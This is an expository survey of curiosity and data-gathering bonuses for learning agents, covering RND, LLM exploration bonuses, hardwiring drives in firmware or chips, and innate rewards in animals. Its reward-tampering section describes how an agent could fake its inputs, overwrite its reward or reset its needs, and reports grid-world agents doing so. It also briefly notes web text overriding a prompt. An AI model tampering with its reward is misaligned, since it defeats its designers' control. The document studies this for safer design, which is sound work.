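> bonus = KL( *p*(*θ* | new data) ‖ *p*(*θ*) )

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far an agent's new beliefs are from its old ones. If a robot gives even odds to two maps of a city and then finds out which is right, it gains one bit. Nobody can calculate this gain exactly for a large network. A substitute that takes less computation is to train several models on the same experience and reward the agent for actions whose results they predict differently.

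**Empowerment** rewards control, with data as a by-product:

> empowerment(*s*) = max over *p*(*a*) of *I*(*A*; *S*′ | *s*)

The quantity *I* measures how much the agent's choice of action *A* determines its later state *S*′, and the maximum is taken over all ways of choosing actions. If each action always leads to the same place, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different places the agent can reach. A robot at a crossroads with four open roads has 2 bits of empowerment, and a robot stuck in a ditch has zero. If the steering fails and sends the robot down one of the four roads at random, its empowerment is also zero, even though it could still end up on any of them. An agent with this bonus still needs data, because it must learn which actions lead where. A designer can also reward an agent for someone else's empowerment. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025)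 describes a writing and coding assistant trained to fill in only easily predicted text, which leaves the important choices to the user.

### The noisy television

If a maze contains a television that shows random static, an agent with a bonus for prediction error will find the television and never leave, because it can't predict the next picture however long it watches. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem.

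Curiosity bonuses can be compared using the example of a robot that can look at either of two screens. The first shows a still picture that is either black or white, and the robot doesn't know which until it looks. The second turns black or white at random every second, and the robot's model already gives each colour a probability of one half. Before each look, the robot states the probability of white. The prediction error is the squared difference between this probability and the result, which counts as 1 for white and 0 for black.

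| Bonus | Still picture, first look | Still picture, each later look | Random screen, each look | Total after 100 looks: still picture | Total after 100 looks: random screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 25 |
| Learning progress | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Information gain | 1 bit | 0 | 0 | 1 bit | 0 |

With a bonus for prediction error, the robot gets 100 times as much reward from the random screen as from the still picture. With either of the other two bonuses, it looks at the still picture once and then has no reason to look at either screen again.

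A fairer assumption is that the robot doesn't know at first how the second screen works. If it starts with the same uniform prior as the slot-machine player, treating every chance of white from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the first frame brings 0.28 bits of information on average. After 100 frames, half of them white, the next frame brings only 0.007 bits, while the prediction error is still 0.25. A robot with an information-gain bonus will watch the screen for a while too, but it can soon get a larger bonus elsewhere.

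The table separates epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and shrinks as more is gathered, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the world and can't be reduced by more data. Prediction error mixes the two. RND avoids one form of this problem because its first network always gives the same output for the same image, leaving nothing random to predict. A television with only two pictures soon becomes familiar to RND, and to an agent that counts visits, but one that never repeats itself can still look new to them for a long time.

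Hou and colleagues argue that most earlier remedies need either strong assumptions about the environment or so much data that noise dominates early exploration. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their learning-progress bonus is zero exactly when the information gain is zero, and otherwise at least a fixed multiple of it. They call the bonus a "monotone indicator" of information gain, which slightly overstates the result, since a lower bound doesn't guarantee that more information always brings a larger bonus. In their tests with added noise, the method explored more of a 3D maze and scored higher in Atari games than rival methods. However, an agent rewarded for learning progress may give up on a subject it could have learned, because it receives almost no reward while its model improves slowly at first.

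### Experiments with games

Burda and colleagues compared three versions of the same agent on six Atari games with rare rewards. One had no bonus, one had a bonus for prediction error and one used RND. Most runs lasted about two billion frames. The table gives the final average scores.

| Game | No bonus | Prediction error | RND | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
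| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

As far as Burda and colleagues knew, RND was the first method to beat the average human at Montezuma's Revenge without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. In a separate test, they hid the game's score from the agent and rewarded it only with the bonus. It still found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level, and 21 in one run. It also scored points, because it had to take keys and open doors to reach some new rooms.

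The agent with the prediction-error bonus scored lower on Montezuma's Revenge than the agent with no bonus. The researchers had set the game to occasionally repeat the player's last action at random. The agent with the bonus ended up moving back and forth between two rooms, where it could not predict whether its next step would take it through the doorway.

RND also brought large gains over no bonus on Private Eye and Venture, although its score on Private Eye stayed far below the average human's. It made little difference on Gravitar and Solaris, and on Pitfall! no version scored any points. Even in Montezuma's Revenge, the agent seldom finished the first level, which has six doors and only four keys. To open the last two doors, the player has to save keys instead of using them on easier doors that bring points immediately. The bonus wasn't large enough to make saving them worthwhile. Burda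 and colleagues conclude that RND helps with local decisions, such as whether to touch an object, but not with plans that span a whole level.

In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 became the first system to beat the standard human score on all 57 games in the usual Atari set. It combined an episodic novelty bonus with a lifelong one based on RND. Go-Explore, another later method, from researchers at Uber, scored several times as much as RND on Montezuma's Revenge. It keeps a list of the situations it has reached and returns to a promising one before exploring further. It also seeks new data, but relies more on memory than on a bonus.

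A bonus can also lower an agent's score. In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) found that RND greatly improved an agent's play in Montezuma's Revenge but made it much worse in James Bond, where points are easier to find. They also cite an earlier comparison in which agents with curiosity bonuses did not consistently beat agents that explored only by occasionally acting at random. Whether a bonus helps therefore depends on how rare the task reward is.

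### Bonuses for language models

When developers train a language model by rewarding correct answers, the model often settles on a few ways of solving problems early in training. Since 2025 several groups have tried to prevent this with curiosity bonuses. Their main difficulty is deciding what counts as new. Two solutions to a maths problem can share almost no words and still use the same idea. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) also warns that if the bonus rewards unlikely words, a model can earn it by writing nonsense.

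Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, first tried visit counts. They turned each written solution into a numerical code and counted how often each code came up, but most solutions got the same code or a neighbouring one. They then used the model's own surprise at what it had written:

> bonus = −(1/*T*) Σₜ log *π*(word *t* | the question and the earlier words)

The sum runs over the *T* words or parts of words in the solution, and *π* is the probability the model gave each one. Dai and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, on maths problems. Its average score over four tests was 48.2 with ordinary training and 50.6 with the bonus. With a different training algorithm, they ran 16 value estimates side by side and rewarded the model for reaching points where these disagreed, which raised the average from 46.5 to 48.6.

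During ordinary training, the model gradually became as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. The surprise bonus makes a confident mistake score lower than a hesitant one, and with it the model remained more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

Other groups give the bonus only where it can do little harm. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) rewards unusual reasoning only when the answer is correct. It measures surprise with a frozen copy of the model, so the standard for novelty doesn't shift during training. In small pilot runs, some alternative ways of rewarding variety made the model perform worse than it did with no bonus.

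Models that act in an environment, such as a simulated house or shop, can gather data in a more literal sense. In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026) penalize an agent for repeated observations instead of giving it the usual bonus for new ones. The agent loses one fortieth of the reward for success whenever it sees text that it has already seen during the same task. If *D* of the *L* observations in an episode are repeats, the agent has seen *L* − *D* different things and its total penalty is proportional to *D*.

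Dupty and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for 100 steps, with and without the penalty. In unfamiliar rooms of a text-based household, the penalty reduced the share of repeated observations from 61.8% to 36.6%, and the agent found the object it needed in 85.9% of tasks instead of 64.8%. After longer training, the agent completed 94.0% of household tasks and 78.3% of tasks in a simulated shop. The best rival method had reached 90.6% and 67.1%, but those figures come from another paper, so the set-up may explain part of the difference. In a more reliable comparison, Dupty and colleagues retrained a rival themselves, and it completed 82.8% of tasks in unfamiliar rooms, against 94.5% for their agent.

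Unlike a novelty bonus, this penalty doesn't let an agent earn more by making an episode longer; the agent can at best avoid losing reward. The penalty doesn't fully protect against a noisy television, since random text never repeats. But the agent would gain nothing by watching, and the success reward would still give it a reason to stop.

*CIGPO* (2026) ties the bonus more closely to the task. The model reads pieces of evidence one after another before it answers a question, and after each piece it earns

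> bonus = log *p*(right answer | evidence so far) − log *p*(right answer | evidence before this piece)

where a frozen model supplies the probabilities. A passage that raises the probability of the right answer from 0.2 to 0.5 earns log 2.5, or about 0.92. An irrelevant passage earns nothing, and a misleading one costs the model something. Added up over all the passages, the intermediate terms cancel, and the total depends only on the first and last probabilities. The model therefore can't collect more by reading forever. The disadvantage is that somebody has to know the right answer already, which limits the method to training.

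*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) tested a bonus for retrieving new documents and found that it did not help. The agent answered questions by looking up paragraphs, and it received an extra 0.1 when it retrieved a set of paragraphs that no other run in the same batch had. Training with the bonus expanded the range of questions the agent could solve less than training with the task reward alone. The evidence is weak because a computer fault stopped training with the bonus after 700 of 1,000 steps. The paper suggests that the bonus had little to add because the untrained model already tried 40 to 45 different series of searches per question.

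Some internal rewards discourage curiosity. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) compared five rewards for confidence and found that performance eventually collapsed with all of them, even with careful tuning. A model rewarded for probable text learned to write very short answers, and one rewarded for low uncertainty learned to repeat itself. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts the RND error instead of adding it as a curiosity reward does, so that a system choosing among several answers avoids the unfamiliar ones.

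Curiosity bonuses seem to produce real gains, but most of the evidence comes from small models, and *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* found no study that compares the methods on a shared benchmark.

### When the information stops helping

An agent that gathers data only as a means stops when the data can no longer change a useful decision, but it may continue if it gets a bonus for gathering data. For example, on the last pull, the slot-machine player from before should use the known machine, worth 0.6, instead of the unknown one, worth 0.5. If a first try of the unknown machine earns a bonus of 0.2, that machine is worth 0.7, so the player tries it even though no pulls remain in which to use the result.

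Burda and colleagues found that once their agent had collected all the points it could reliably get in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, it often began interacting with hazards. It jumped back and forth over a rolling skull, ran between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. They suggest that these situations kept earning a bonus because they are hard to reach and so remained rare in the agent's experience.

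A bonus can also divert an agent before it has finished its task. Suppose the delivery robot can either deliver a parcel for 10 points or spend the same time driving down 12 new streets, with a count bonus and a weight of 1. The streets earn 12 points, so a robot that compares one trip at a time chooses them over the delivery. On a second round the same streets earn only 12/√2, or about 8.5, and the robot delivers the parcel. With a weight of 0.5, it would have delivered the parcel the first time. If the streets had random advertising screens and the bonus rewarded prediction error, the robot would keep earning a bonus for the detour no matter how often it repeated it.

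A global count bonus therefore fades by itself, at least if the supply of new states runs out. Designers can also fade the weight on a schedule. Dai and colleagues compared several schedules on their maths problems:

| Schedule for the bonus weight | Average score |
|---|---|
| No bonus | 48.2 |
| Constant weight | 48.2 |
| Straight-line decrease | 48.7 |
| Cosine curve | 49.7 |
| High at first, then a sudden drop | 50.6 |

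With a constant weight, the bonus brought no gain. The best schedule kept exploration strong early and then removed it, so the model could settle on what worked. This is one experiment with one small model, but the result fits the idea that exploration is most useful at the beginning.

Dai and colleagues also cap the bonus. Their total reward is

> *r* + *ω* × min( |*r*|/*κ*, *α* × bonus )

where *r* is the task reward, *ω* is the weight that fades, *α* sets the scale of the bonus and *κ* sets the cap. If *κ* is 3 and *ω* is 1, the bonus can't exceed a third of the task reward. A wrong answer worth −1 then scores at most −0.67, however surprising it is, and the model can't make up for mistakes by being original.

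Fixed schedules and caps need tuning for each task. Chen and colleagues adjust the weight automatically by training two policies side by side, one for the task reward alone and one for the task reward plus the bonus. The algorithm gives the task more weight when the second policy earns less task reward than the first, and less weight when it earns more. They report consistent gains across 61 Atari games. The method matched RND in Montezuma's Revenge and an agent without a bonus in James Bond.

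Reducing the weight makes the problem smaller but doesn't guarantee that the best policy for the combined reward is also the best for the task, as *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) points out. The paper extends a method that does give this guarantee, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published in 1999. In the original method, the designer assigns a number *Φ*(*s*), called a potential, to every state, and each step earns

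> bonus = *γΦ*(*s*′) − *Φ*(*s*)

where *γ* is the factor by which the agent discounts later rewards. An agent that enters a promising state earns its potential, and gives it back on leaving. If the potential is zero at the end of every episode, the discounted bonuses add up to the same amount whatever the agent did in between. They can speed up training, but they can't change which policy is best.

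The choice between these methods depends on what the designer wants the machine to do. A potential-based bonus or one that fades to zero suits a robot that should explore only as long as this helps with deliveries. Neither suits a machine that should keep gathering data whatever its task, such as a survey robot. For that machine, the designer should keep the bonus in place and choose a formula that doesn't reward noise. Even a bonus that fades completely can leave a habit of exploring. Later training on the task alone removes the habit only where it lowers the task reward, so a robot that lost no reward by looking at every new street may keep looking.

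## Fixing a data-gathering drive in firmware or silicon

A survey robot should keep gathering data whatever its task, so its designer may want to store the drive to do so where later training, the owner or an intruder can't easily change it. The designer also has to decide what to store. It could be a rule for acting, such as "photograph every new street", or a reward, such as 1 point for each new street, which leaves the robot to learn how to earn it.

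### Five places for a drive

| Place | What the designer stores | When it acts | Who can change it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run-time instructions | A sentence or setting that tells the system to look for data | Whenever the system reads it | Anyone who can edit the prompt or settings | The system ignores it, or another instruction cancels it |
| Trained weights | A learned habit of looking | Whenever the network chooses an action | Anyone who can retrain or replace the network | Later training weakens it, or it doesn't carry over to new situations |
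| Reward code | A formula for a bonus | During training, or when the system compares plans | Programmers, and a system that can edit its own code | The formula rewards the wrong thing |
| Signed firmware | A formula or a recording routine | Whenever other parts of the device run it or use its output | Whoever holds the signing key | A mistake lasts until the next update, or a thief gets the key |
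| Read-only memory or fixed circuits | The same, as permanent bits or wiring | The same | Nobody, without replacing the chip | A mistake stays in every unit sold |

A language model that steers the robot might have the sentence "check the traffic cameras before choosing a road" in its prompt. Adding the sentence needs no training, but the model may not act on it. In experiments by Akke and colleagues, instructions to explore did not help. Text on a web page can also override the sentence if the model wrongly treats that text as an instruction.

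A habit in the trained weights is spread over many parameters that also do other things, so an engineer can't easily find, check or lock it separately. Reward code is much easier to inspect, because a bonus formula may take only a few lines.

To protect firmware, a manufacturer uses a secret key to calculate a signature, a long number that matches only that exact version. When the device starts, a small program in read-only memory checks the signature and blocks any firmware that doesn't match. This prevents both a robot that rewrites its own files and the robot's owner from altering a formula in the firmware. But the check only establishes where the firmware came from, so the device will still run a faulty formula if the manufacturer signed it.

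Even the manufacturer can't correct a drive built into read-only memory or fixed circuits in robots it has already sold. Chip designers sometimes let firmware override faulty instructions in read-only memory. This makes repairs possible, but it also lets anyone who can change the firmware override those instructions.

Training that only adjusts parameters does not change reward code, wherever the code is stored. Moving the code into firmware or silicon therefore mainly adds protection against people, other programs and a machine that can edit its own files.

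### LeCun's unchangeable cost module

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), the computer scientist Yann LeCun proposes a machine whose basic drives are in a part that never learns. The position paper does not test the design.

The machine measures its "discomfort" as a single number, which it acts to keep low over the long run. Part of this number comes from the intrinsic cost, a fixed module that scores the current situation or a predicted one. In a robot, it might give a high cost to extreme heat, excessive force or a low battery. The rest comes from the critic, a module that learns to predict the future intrinsic cost. The machine stores past situations with their costs and trains the critic to predict later costs from earlier situations. A delivery robot's critic could learn this way that driving past the last charging station leads to a flat battery 20 minutes later.

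To plan, the machine proposes a series of actions, predicts what will follow with its world model, adds up the predicted costs and changes the actions to reduce the total. It then carries out the first action or the first few, and starts again. LeCun also describes a faster mode, in which a trained policy turns what the machine perceives directly into an action, without using the world model or the cost.

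In this design, curiosity is one of the drives that LeCun says "may be included" in the intrinsic cost, so that the world model trains on more varied situations. He distinguishes five ways of learning about the world, from passively watching a video to acting and observing the results. He thinks the more active ways may require built-in drives that direct the machine to places where its world model is inexact or uncertain. He gives no formula for such a drive and leaves open how much a machine could learn just by watching.

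LeCun says the intrinsic cost must be impossible to change, either through learning or from outside, to prevent the machine's behaviour from collapsing or drifting in a bad direction. Similarly, *Towards Self-constructive Artificial Intelligence* (Corbacho, 2019) formally defines an agent whose drives and learning algorithm stay the same over time, while its learned routines and the connections between them change.

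But LeCun's cost module is less fixed than the word "immutable" suggests. Its output is a weighted sum,

> intrinsic cost = *u*₁ × cost₁ + *u*₂ × cost₂ + …

and another module, the configurator, sets the weights *u* to suit the task at hand. Suppose the robot can take a familiar street with a battery cost of 2 or a new street with a battery cost of 3, and a curiosity term subtracts 2 for the new street. If both terms have a weight of 1, the new street has a total cost of 1 and the robot takes it. If the configurator sets the weight for curiosity to zero, the robot takes the familiar street. The curiosity formula is intact in both cases, but in the second it has no influence.

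The module also depends on the perception module, which gives it an estimate of the situation rather than raw camera images. If the perception module keeps learning, the way it encodes this estimate may change. For example, a circuit might lower the cost whenever the twelfth number in the encoding is high, because that number stands for unfamiliar buildings. After more training, the same number might stand for wet roads, and the robot would start looking for those instead. A designer could prevent this by freezing the relevant part of the perception module, but the robot would then be unable to improve that part.

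Writing the cost terms may be harder still. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* argues that such machines could be controllable and kind, as LeCun claims they would be, but only if somebody solves a hard technical problem with the intrinsic cost. For curiosity, at least, designers can start from the bonus formulas already used in software.

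### Chips that learn from reward

Some neuromorphic research chips, whose circuits imitate neurons that send each other brief pulses, can calculate a reward and learn from it without another computer. *Closed-loop experiments on the BrainScaleS-2 architecture* (2020) describes one that learned to play a simplified version of the video game Pong. Each connection on the chip keeps a trace of how closely the pulses of its two neurons have recently followed one another. The learning rule multiplies this trace by the reward to determine how much to change the connection, so a reward of zero leaves it unchanged.

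The same small processor on the chip ran the game and calculated the changes. It is programmable, so the reward rule was not fixed in the silicon. The prototype in *Demonstrating Advantages of Neuromorphic Computation* (2018) had only 32 neurons and 1,024 connections, which limited it to simple tasks.

*All On-Board* (Nesbit, Michel and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete reinforcement-learning system running on Intel's Loihi 2 chip. The task was to keep a pole upright on a moving cart, and the chip simulated the cart and pole too. The chip sorted each combination of the pole's angle and speed into one of 72 states. For each state, it stored one value for pushing the cart left and another for pushing it right. The reward was 1 while the pole was up and the cart within bounds, and −1 otherwise. After each push, the chip updated that push's stored value using the reward and the value of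 the next state. Training on the chip produced as many successful agents as training on an ordinary processor, in half the time and with about a hundredth of the dynamic power.

This is fairly close to a reward in firmware, since the simulation that produces the reward runs in the chip's microcode, a very low-level kind of program. But the reward is for balancing. The chip explores only because one module sometimes replaces the chosen push with a random one, less often over time. A visit-count bonus would need little more than 72 counters and a formula, so hardware limits probably don't explain the lack of a curiosity reward.

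Related projects are also about control. In *Bellman Memory Units*, Banerjee, Rounak and Pakrashi (2025) balanced a pole with Intel's earlier Loihi chip. In *Training slow silicon neurons to control extremely fast robots*, Ambrosini, Blakowski and colleagues (2026) trained a chip to play air hockey, using an ordinary computer as part of the learning system.

### Chips that contain a finished model

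Other engineers have built trained weights into the chip itself. The start-up Taalas makes a processor called HC1 that contains Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Bajic's company post, *The path to ubiquitous AI*, gives its speed as 17,000 tokens per second per user, nearly ten times that of the best alternative. That comparison rests partly on Taalas's own measurements. The chip can't run any other model, as heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* reports.

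According to Outlook Business' *AMD To Acquire Chip Startup Taalas To Boost AI Inference Capabilities*, AMD announced in August 2026 that it would buy Taalas, and it planned to combine the startup's technology with its own graphics processors. A Russian news article, *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026), reports that AMD has completed the purchase for up to 2.9 billion dollars. It also reports that changing the built-in model requires a new chip, which takes about two months to make.

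Several research designs take a similar approach. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) encodes a model's weights in the shape of the chip's metal wiring. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) compares its chips, which each hold one model, to the game cartridges of the 1980s and 1990s.

A chip of this kind would preserve a data-gathering habit that the model had learned in training. If a developer trained a model to look things up whenever it was unsure and then had its weights built into the chip, no later training could change them. The habit could still disappear in use, because HC1 accepts adapters, small sets of extra parameters that adjust the model's behaviour. *ROMA* (2025) also combines a permanent base model with adapters in rewritable memory. An adapter trained to make the model answer without looking anything up could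 cancel the habit, and an instruction in the prompt might do the same. The chip also produces only text, so it can't search for anything unless separate software carries out its requests.

No published system appears to have a data-gathering drive in its firmware or fixed circuits. The neuromorphic chips have rewards, though not for gathering data, and the fixed-weight chips have no reward. Companies seldom publish their firmware, so an unpublished example may exist.

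### What a smart television does

Devices that collect data through built-in software are common, but they don't need a drive to do it. *Watching TV with the Second-Party* (Anselmi, Callejo and colleagues, 2024) measured such collection in smart televisions from LG and Samsung. The sets frequently sample what is on the screen, reduce the samples to short codes and send the codes to a server, which compares them with a library of known programmes and advertisements. The manufacturer can then sort viewers into groups for advertisers. This software is part of the operating system, one level above firmware.

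Anselmi and colleagues recorded each set's network traffic for an hour at a time. They couldn't read the encrypted contents, so they identified the recognition servers by name and measured how much data went to and from them. The table gives the results in Britain, with tracking switched on and the user logged in. The Samsung figures are totals for several servers.

| What the television was doing | LG, kilobytes in an hour | Samsung, kilobytes in an hour |
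|---|---|---|
| Showing its home page | 265 | 186 |
| Showing a broadcast channel from the antenna | 4,760 | 750 |
| Showing a laptop or games console by cable | 4,297 | 387 |
| Showing Netflix or YouTube in an app | 264 | 190 |

The LG set exchanged about 18 times as much data during a broadcast as on its home page. It exchanged nearly as much when it served only as a screen for another device. According to LG's documentation, the software takes a sample every 10 milliseconds. The traffic came every 15 seconds, so each batch may have covered about 1,500 samples.

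The television can do all this without preferring more data to less. It doesn't switch to an unfamiliar channel to collect something new, and it would presumably keep sending codes for a programme it had shown a hundred times. Anselmi and colleagues suggest that copyright or agreements with the streaming companies explain the low traffic during Netflix. Logging out made no real difference, but opting out of tracking stopped all traffic to these servers.

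Like the delivery robot's logging loop, this routine serves someone else's goal. If the television had a drive for viewing data, it might recommend unfamiliar programmes to record viewers' reactions, or try to persuade people not to opt out. To do either, it would have to choose actions by how much data they would bring.

### When a reward circuit has no effect

A reward influences behaviour only if a learning algorithm uses it to change the policy or a planner uses it to rank possible actions before choosing one. In a system that does neither, a circuit that calculates a reward has no effect on behaviour.

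A curiosity circuit attached to HC1 might report a high score whenever the model read something unfamiliar, but the score couldn't change weights built into the chip. An engineer could instead use the score to train an adapter, or have the model write several possible requests for information and let separate software send the one with the highest predicted score. Either way, the drive would depend on software outside the fixed circuit, and anyone who could change that software could disconnect the drive.

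LeCun's machine has the same limitation in its fast mode, where the policy selects actions without using the cost. The built-in curiosity term would affect a quick decision only if earlier training had given the policy a tendency to explore.

### Why counting bits is not enough

Firmware in a memory card or a network adapter handles bits without any record of what they are about. The simplest drive it could contain is a reward for storing more bits. The next table applies three possible measures to a robot's memory card, assuming that the card starts empty and that compression halves the size of the map.

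| What the robot stores | Gigabytes written | Gigabytes not already on the card | Gigabytes added after compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new street map | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Nine more copies of the map | 9 | 0 | Almost 0 |
| Random noise | 9 | 9 | 9 |

A robot rewarded for each gigabyte it writes can earn nine times as much from copies of a map as from the original. The other two measures remove the reward for copies, but they still reward noise. Compression works by finding patterns, and random noise has none, so it takes up as much space after compression as before. All three measures would also give almost no reward for a single message that the bridge is jammed, though that message might save the robot 20 minutes.

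The bonuses for learning progress and information gain avoid this problem, but they depend on how the robot's predictions change. Those predictions come from a world model, which can't be part of a fixed circuit because it has to keep learning. Firmware can contain the formula for each bonus, but its inputs come from parameters that training changes.

Random network distillation would suit silicon better than most methods, because one of its two networks never changes and could go into read-only memory. The other network learns to copy the first, so it needs rewritable memory. If a fault or the robot itself erased this network, everything the robot had already seen would count as new again. Visit counts have the same weakness, since resetting the counters restores the full bonus for every street.

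A drive to gather one narrow kind of data is more practical. A robot's positioning chip could divide a city into squares 10 metres wide and give the robot 1 point each time it enters a new square. The robot would get no points for copying data or recording camera noise. The formula is simple enough to check before it goes into firmware, though it would give as many points for driving through an empty car park as for finding a new road.

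### Tampering with the reward

Even a correct formula in a protected chip can be fooled. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* explains why in its discussion of reward tampering.

 

As this 2025 paper points out, the computer that stores a capable reinforcement learning agent's reward is part of the world in which the agent acts. Reinforcement learning theory treats the source of reward as outside the agent's reach, but if the agent can influence that computer, the policy with the highest long-term reward may be to set the reward to its maximum and keep it there.

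Researchers call it wireheading when an agent interferes with the measurement of its reward. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats this as a special case of reward hacking, which covers exploiting any flaw in a reward. A robot that drives round an empty car park to collect new squares is hacking a poorly chosen reward, and a better formula may solve the problem. If the robot instead feeds false positions to its positioning chip, it is wireheading. To prevent this, the paper recommends designs in which the agent doesn't control its reward signal and can't learn to.

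An agent could interfere with the data that go into the formula, the formula itself, or the result on its way to the learning algorithm. Signed firmware or a fixed circuit protects only the formula. The robot could still play films of unfamiliar streets to its camera, or overwrite the reward after the chip sends it to ordinary memory.

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested what happens when an agent can change the input but not the formula. The agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. Besides the reward for reaching the goal, it had three artificial needs, for exploring, grasping objects and opening doors. Each need was a number between 0 and 1 that started at 0.5 and grew over time. Seeing a view that was new in that attempt lowered the need to explore by 0.1. The formula was

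> drive = explore² + grasp² + open²
>
> reward = drive before the step − drive after the step

The drive starts at 3 × 0.5², or 0.75. Ignoring growth, the first new view lowers it by 0.5² − 0.4², so the agent earns 0.09. Metoyer also gave some agents an action that set all three needs to zero. Using it at the start earned the full 0.75, and using it again immediately earned nothing. If the agent waited for the needs to grow back, their growth counted as negative reward and cancelled the gain from the next reset. An agent could therefore never earn more than 0.75 from its needs in one attempt. Reaching the goal by a typical shortest route added about 0.98, so the best plan was to reset the needs once or twice and still finish the task.

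The trained agents didn't find this plan. With the reset action, they learned the task in 2 of 80 training runs, against 71 of 80 without it. In a second grid world, they learned it in 0 of 20 runs with the action and 20 of 20 without it. Agents with the reset action kept choosing actions almost at random. In one comparison, a built-in drive with an unprotected input was worse than no drive. Agents with only the task reward succeeded in 11 of 20 runs, while agents that also had the resettable needs succeeded in 1.

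The agents learned the task in every run when each reset carried a penalty of 0.1, but in only 3 of 20 runs when the penalty was 0.01. These results come from small grid worlds and one learning algorithm, so they don't show how a more capable agent would behave. A good planner might reset its needs once and then do its work. The results do show that limiting how much an agent can gain by tampering isn't always enough to keep an ordinary learning algorithm on its task.

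A data-gathering drive is especially hard to protect from tampering. A circuit that rewards a full battery can read a sensor sealed inside the battery, but one that rewards new data has to read a camera or a network connection, and the robot must be free to point the camera and choose the connection to gather data. It also isn't obvious which of the robot's choices count as tampering. A robot that stays at the depot may learn a lot about the city by watching real films of unfamiliar streets, but it would learn nothing true about the city from films of invented ones. The circuit would need some independent way to tell the real films from the invented ones.

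### Whether hardwiring is worth it

The best argument for hardwiring is stability. Later training can weaken a learned habit of exploring, but a reward in a fixed circuit would keep counteracting this for as long as the robot learns from it. A company that leases survey robots might also want hardwiring so that customers can't switch off the surveying to save battery charge. And if the reward is a short formula in read-only memory, an inspector who has checked it once doesn't have to check it again after every software update.

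Fixed circuits can also take fewer resources to run. *Stateless Stochastic Computing for Generative AI on Superconducting Logic* (2026) estimates that making its chip's weights changeable would take 6.8 to 11 times as much logic, plus memory for the weights. This saving matters for a large network that runs constantly, but it is a weak reason to hardwire a curiosity formula, which is tiny by comparison.

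The main argument against hardwiring is that designers often get rewards wrong at first, as with the game-playing agent that moved back and forth between two rooms for its bonus. A programmer can correct such a mistake in software in an afternoon, but in read-only memory it would remain in every robot until someone replaced the chip. Even a good bonus may need to fade during training, as in the best schedule Dai and colleagues tried. A circuit could include such a schedule, but its designer would have to know in advance when exploration stops being useful.

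Some chip designers object to fixing whole models for a similar reason. *Exstill* (2026) argues that a chip built for one model is obsolete as soon as the model changes. Its design fixes only the structure of the network and leaves the weights free. A robot's designer could likewise fix limits in hardware and leave the drive in software. For instance, a circuit could cap the bonus at a third of the task reward, or a physical switch could cut power to the camera in a private home. Errors in the drive would then be easy to correct, and neither the robot nor an intruder could remove the limits by changing the software.

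Many machines would gain little from a hardwired drive. A simple device such as a weather sensor needs only a routine that takes a reading every minute. A machine that plans well can work out when data are worth gathering, and a permanent reward for gathering data might only make it check a traffic camera on days when the picture is useless. Hardwiring is more useful to a machine between these two, one that learns for years but can't foresee what its data will be good for, although such a machine would also have the most time to find ways of fooling the circuit.

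## Innate rewards in animals and how evolution sets them

Animals already have the kind of innate rewards that the designer of the survey robot wants. A newborn rat doesn't have to learn that milk is good or that a burn is bad. Psychologists call things like food, water and warmth primary reinforcers, because they strengthen the behaviour that led to them without the animal first having to learn their value. Pain is a primary punisher. A learned, or secondary, reinforcer, such as the sound of a tin opener for a cat, works only because it has come to predict a primary one.

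The two kinds are hard to tell apart just by watching an animal. *Seeking motivation and reward* defines a reward as anything that triggers and reinforces approach, whatever the animal feels. Food, drugs and new sights all qualify. To find out which are primary, researchers have to know what the animal has experienced before or look at how its brain produces the reward.

An animal's reward signal always arises inside the animal, even when something outside, such as juice, triggers it. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) therefore calls the usual diagram of reinforcement learning, in which the environment sends the agent its reward, seriously misleading for animals. In the paper's version, part of the body acts as a critic that evaluates what is happening and sends the result to the learning part of the brain.

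### How a tone gains value

Suppose a monkey hears a tone just before it gets some juice. The tone means nothing to it at first. In the standard model of learning, each pairing changes the value of the tone in proportion to a prediction error:

> error = reward received − reward predicted
>
> new prediction = old prediction + *α* × error

where *α* is the learning rate. The table shows the calculation for juice worth 1 and a learning rate of 0.2.

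| Trial | Prediction when the tone sounds | Error at the time of the juice | New prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.89 |
| 11, without juice | 0.89 | −0.89 | 0.71 |

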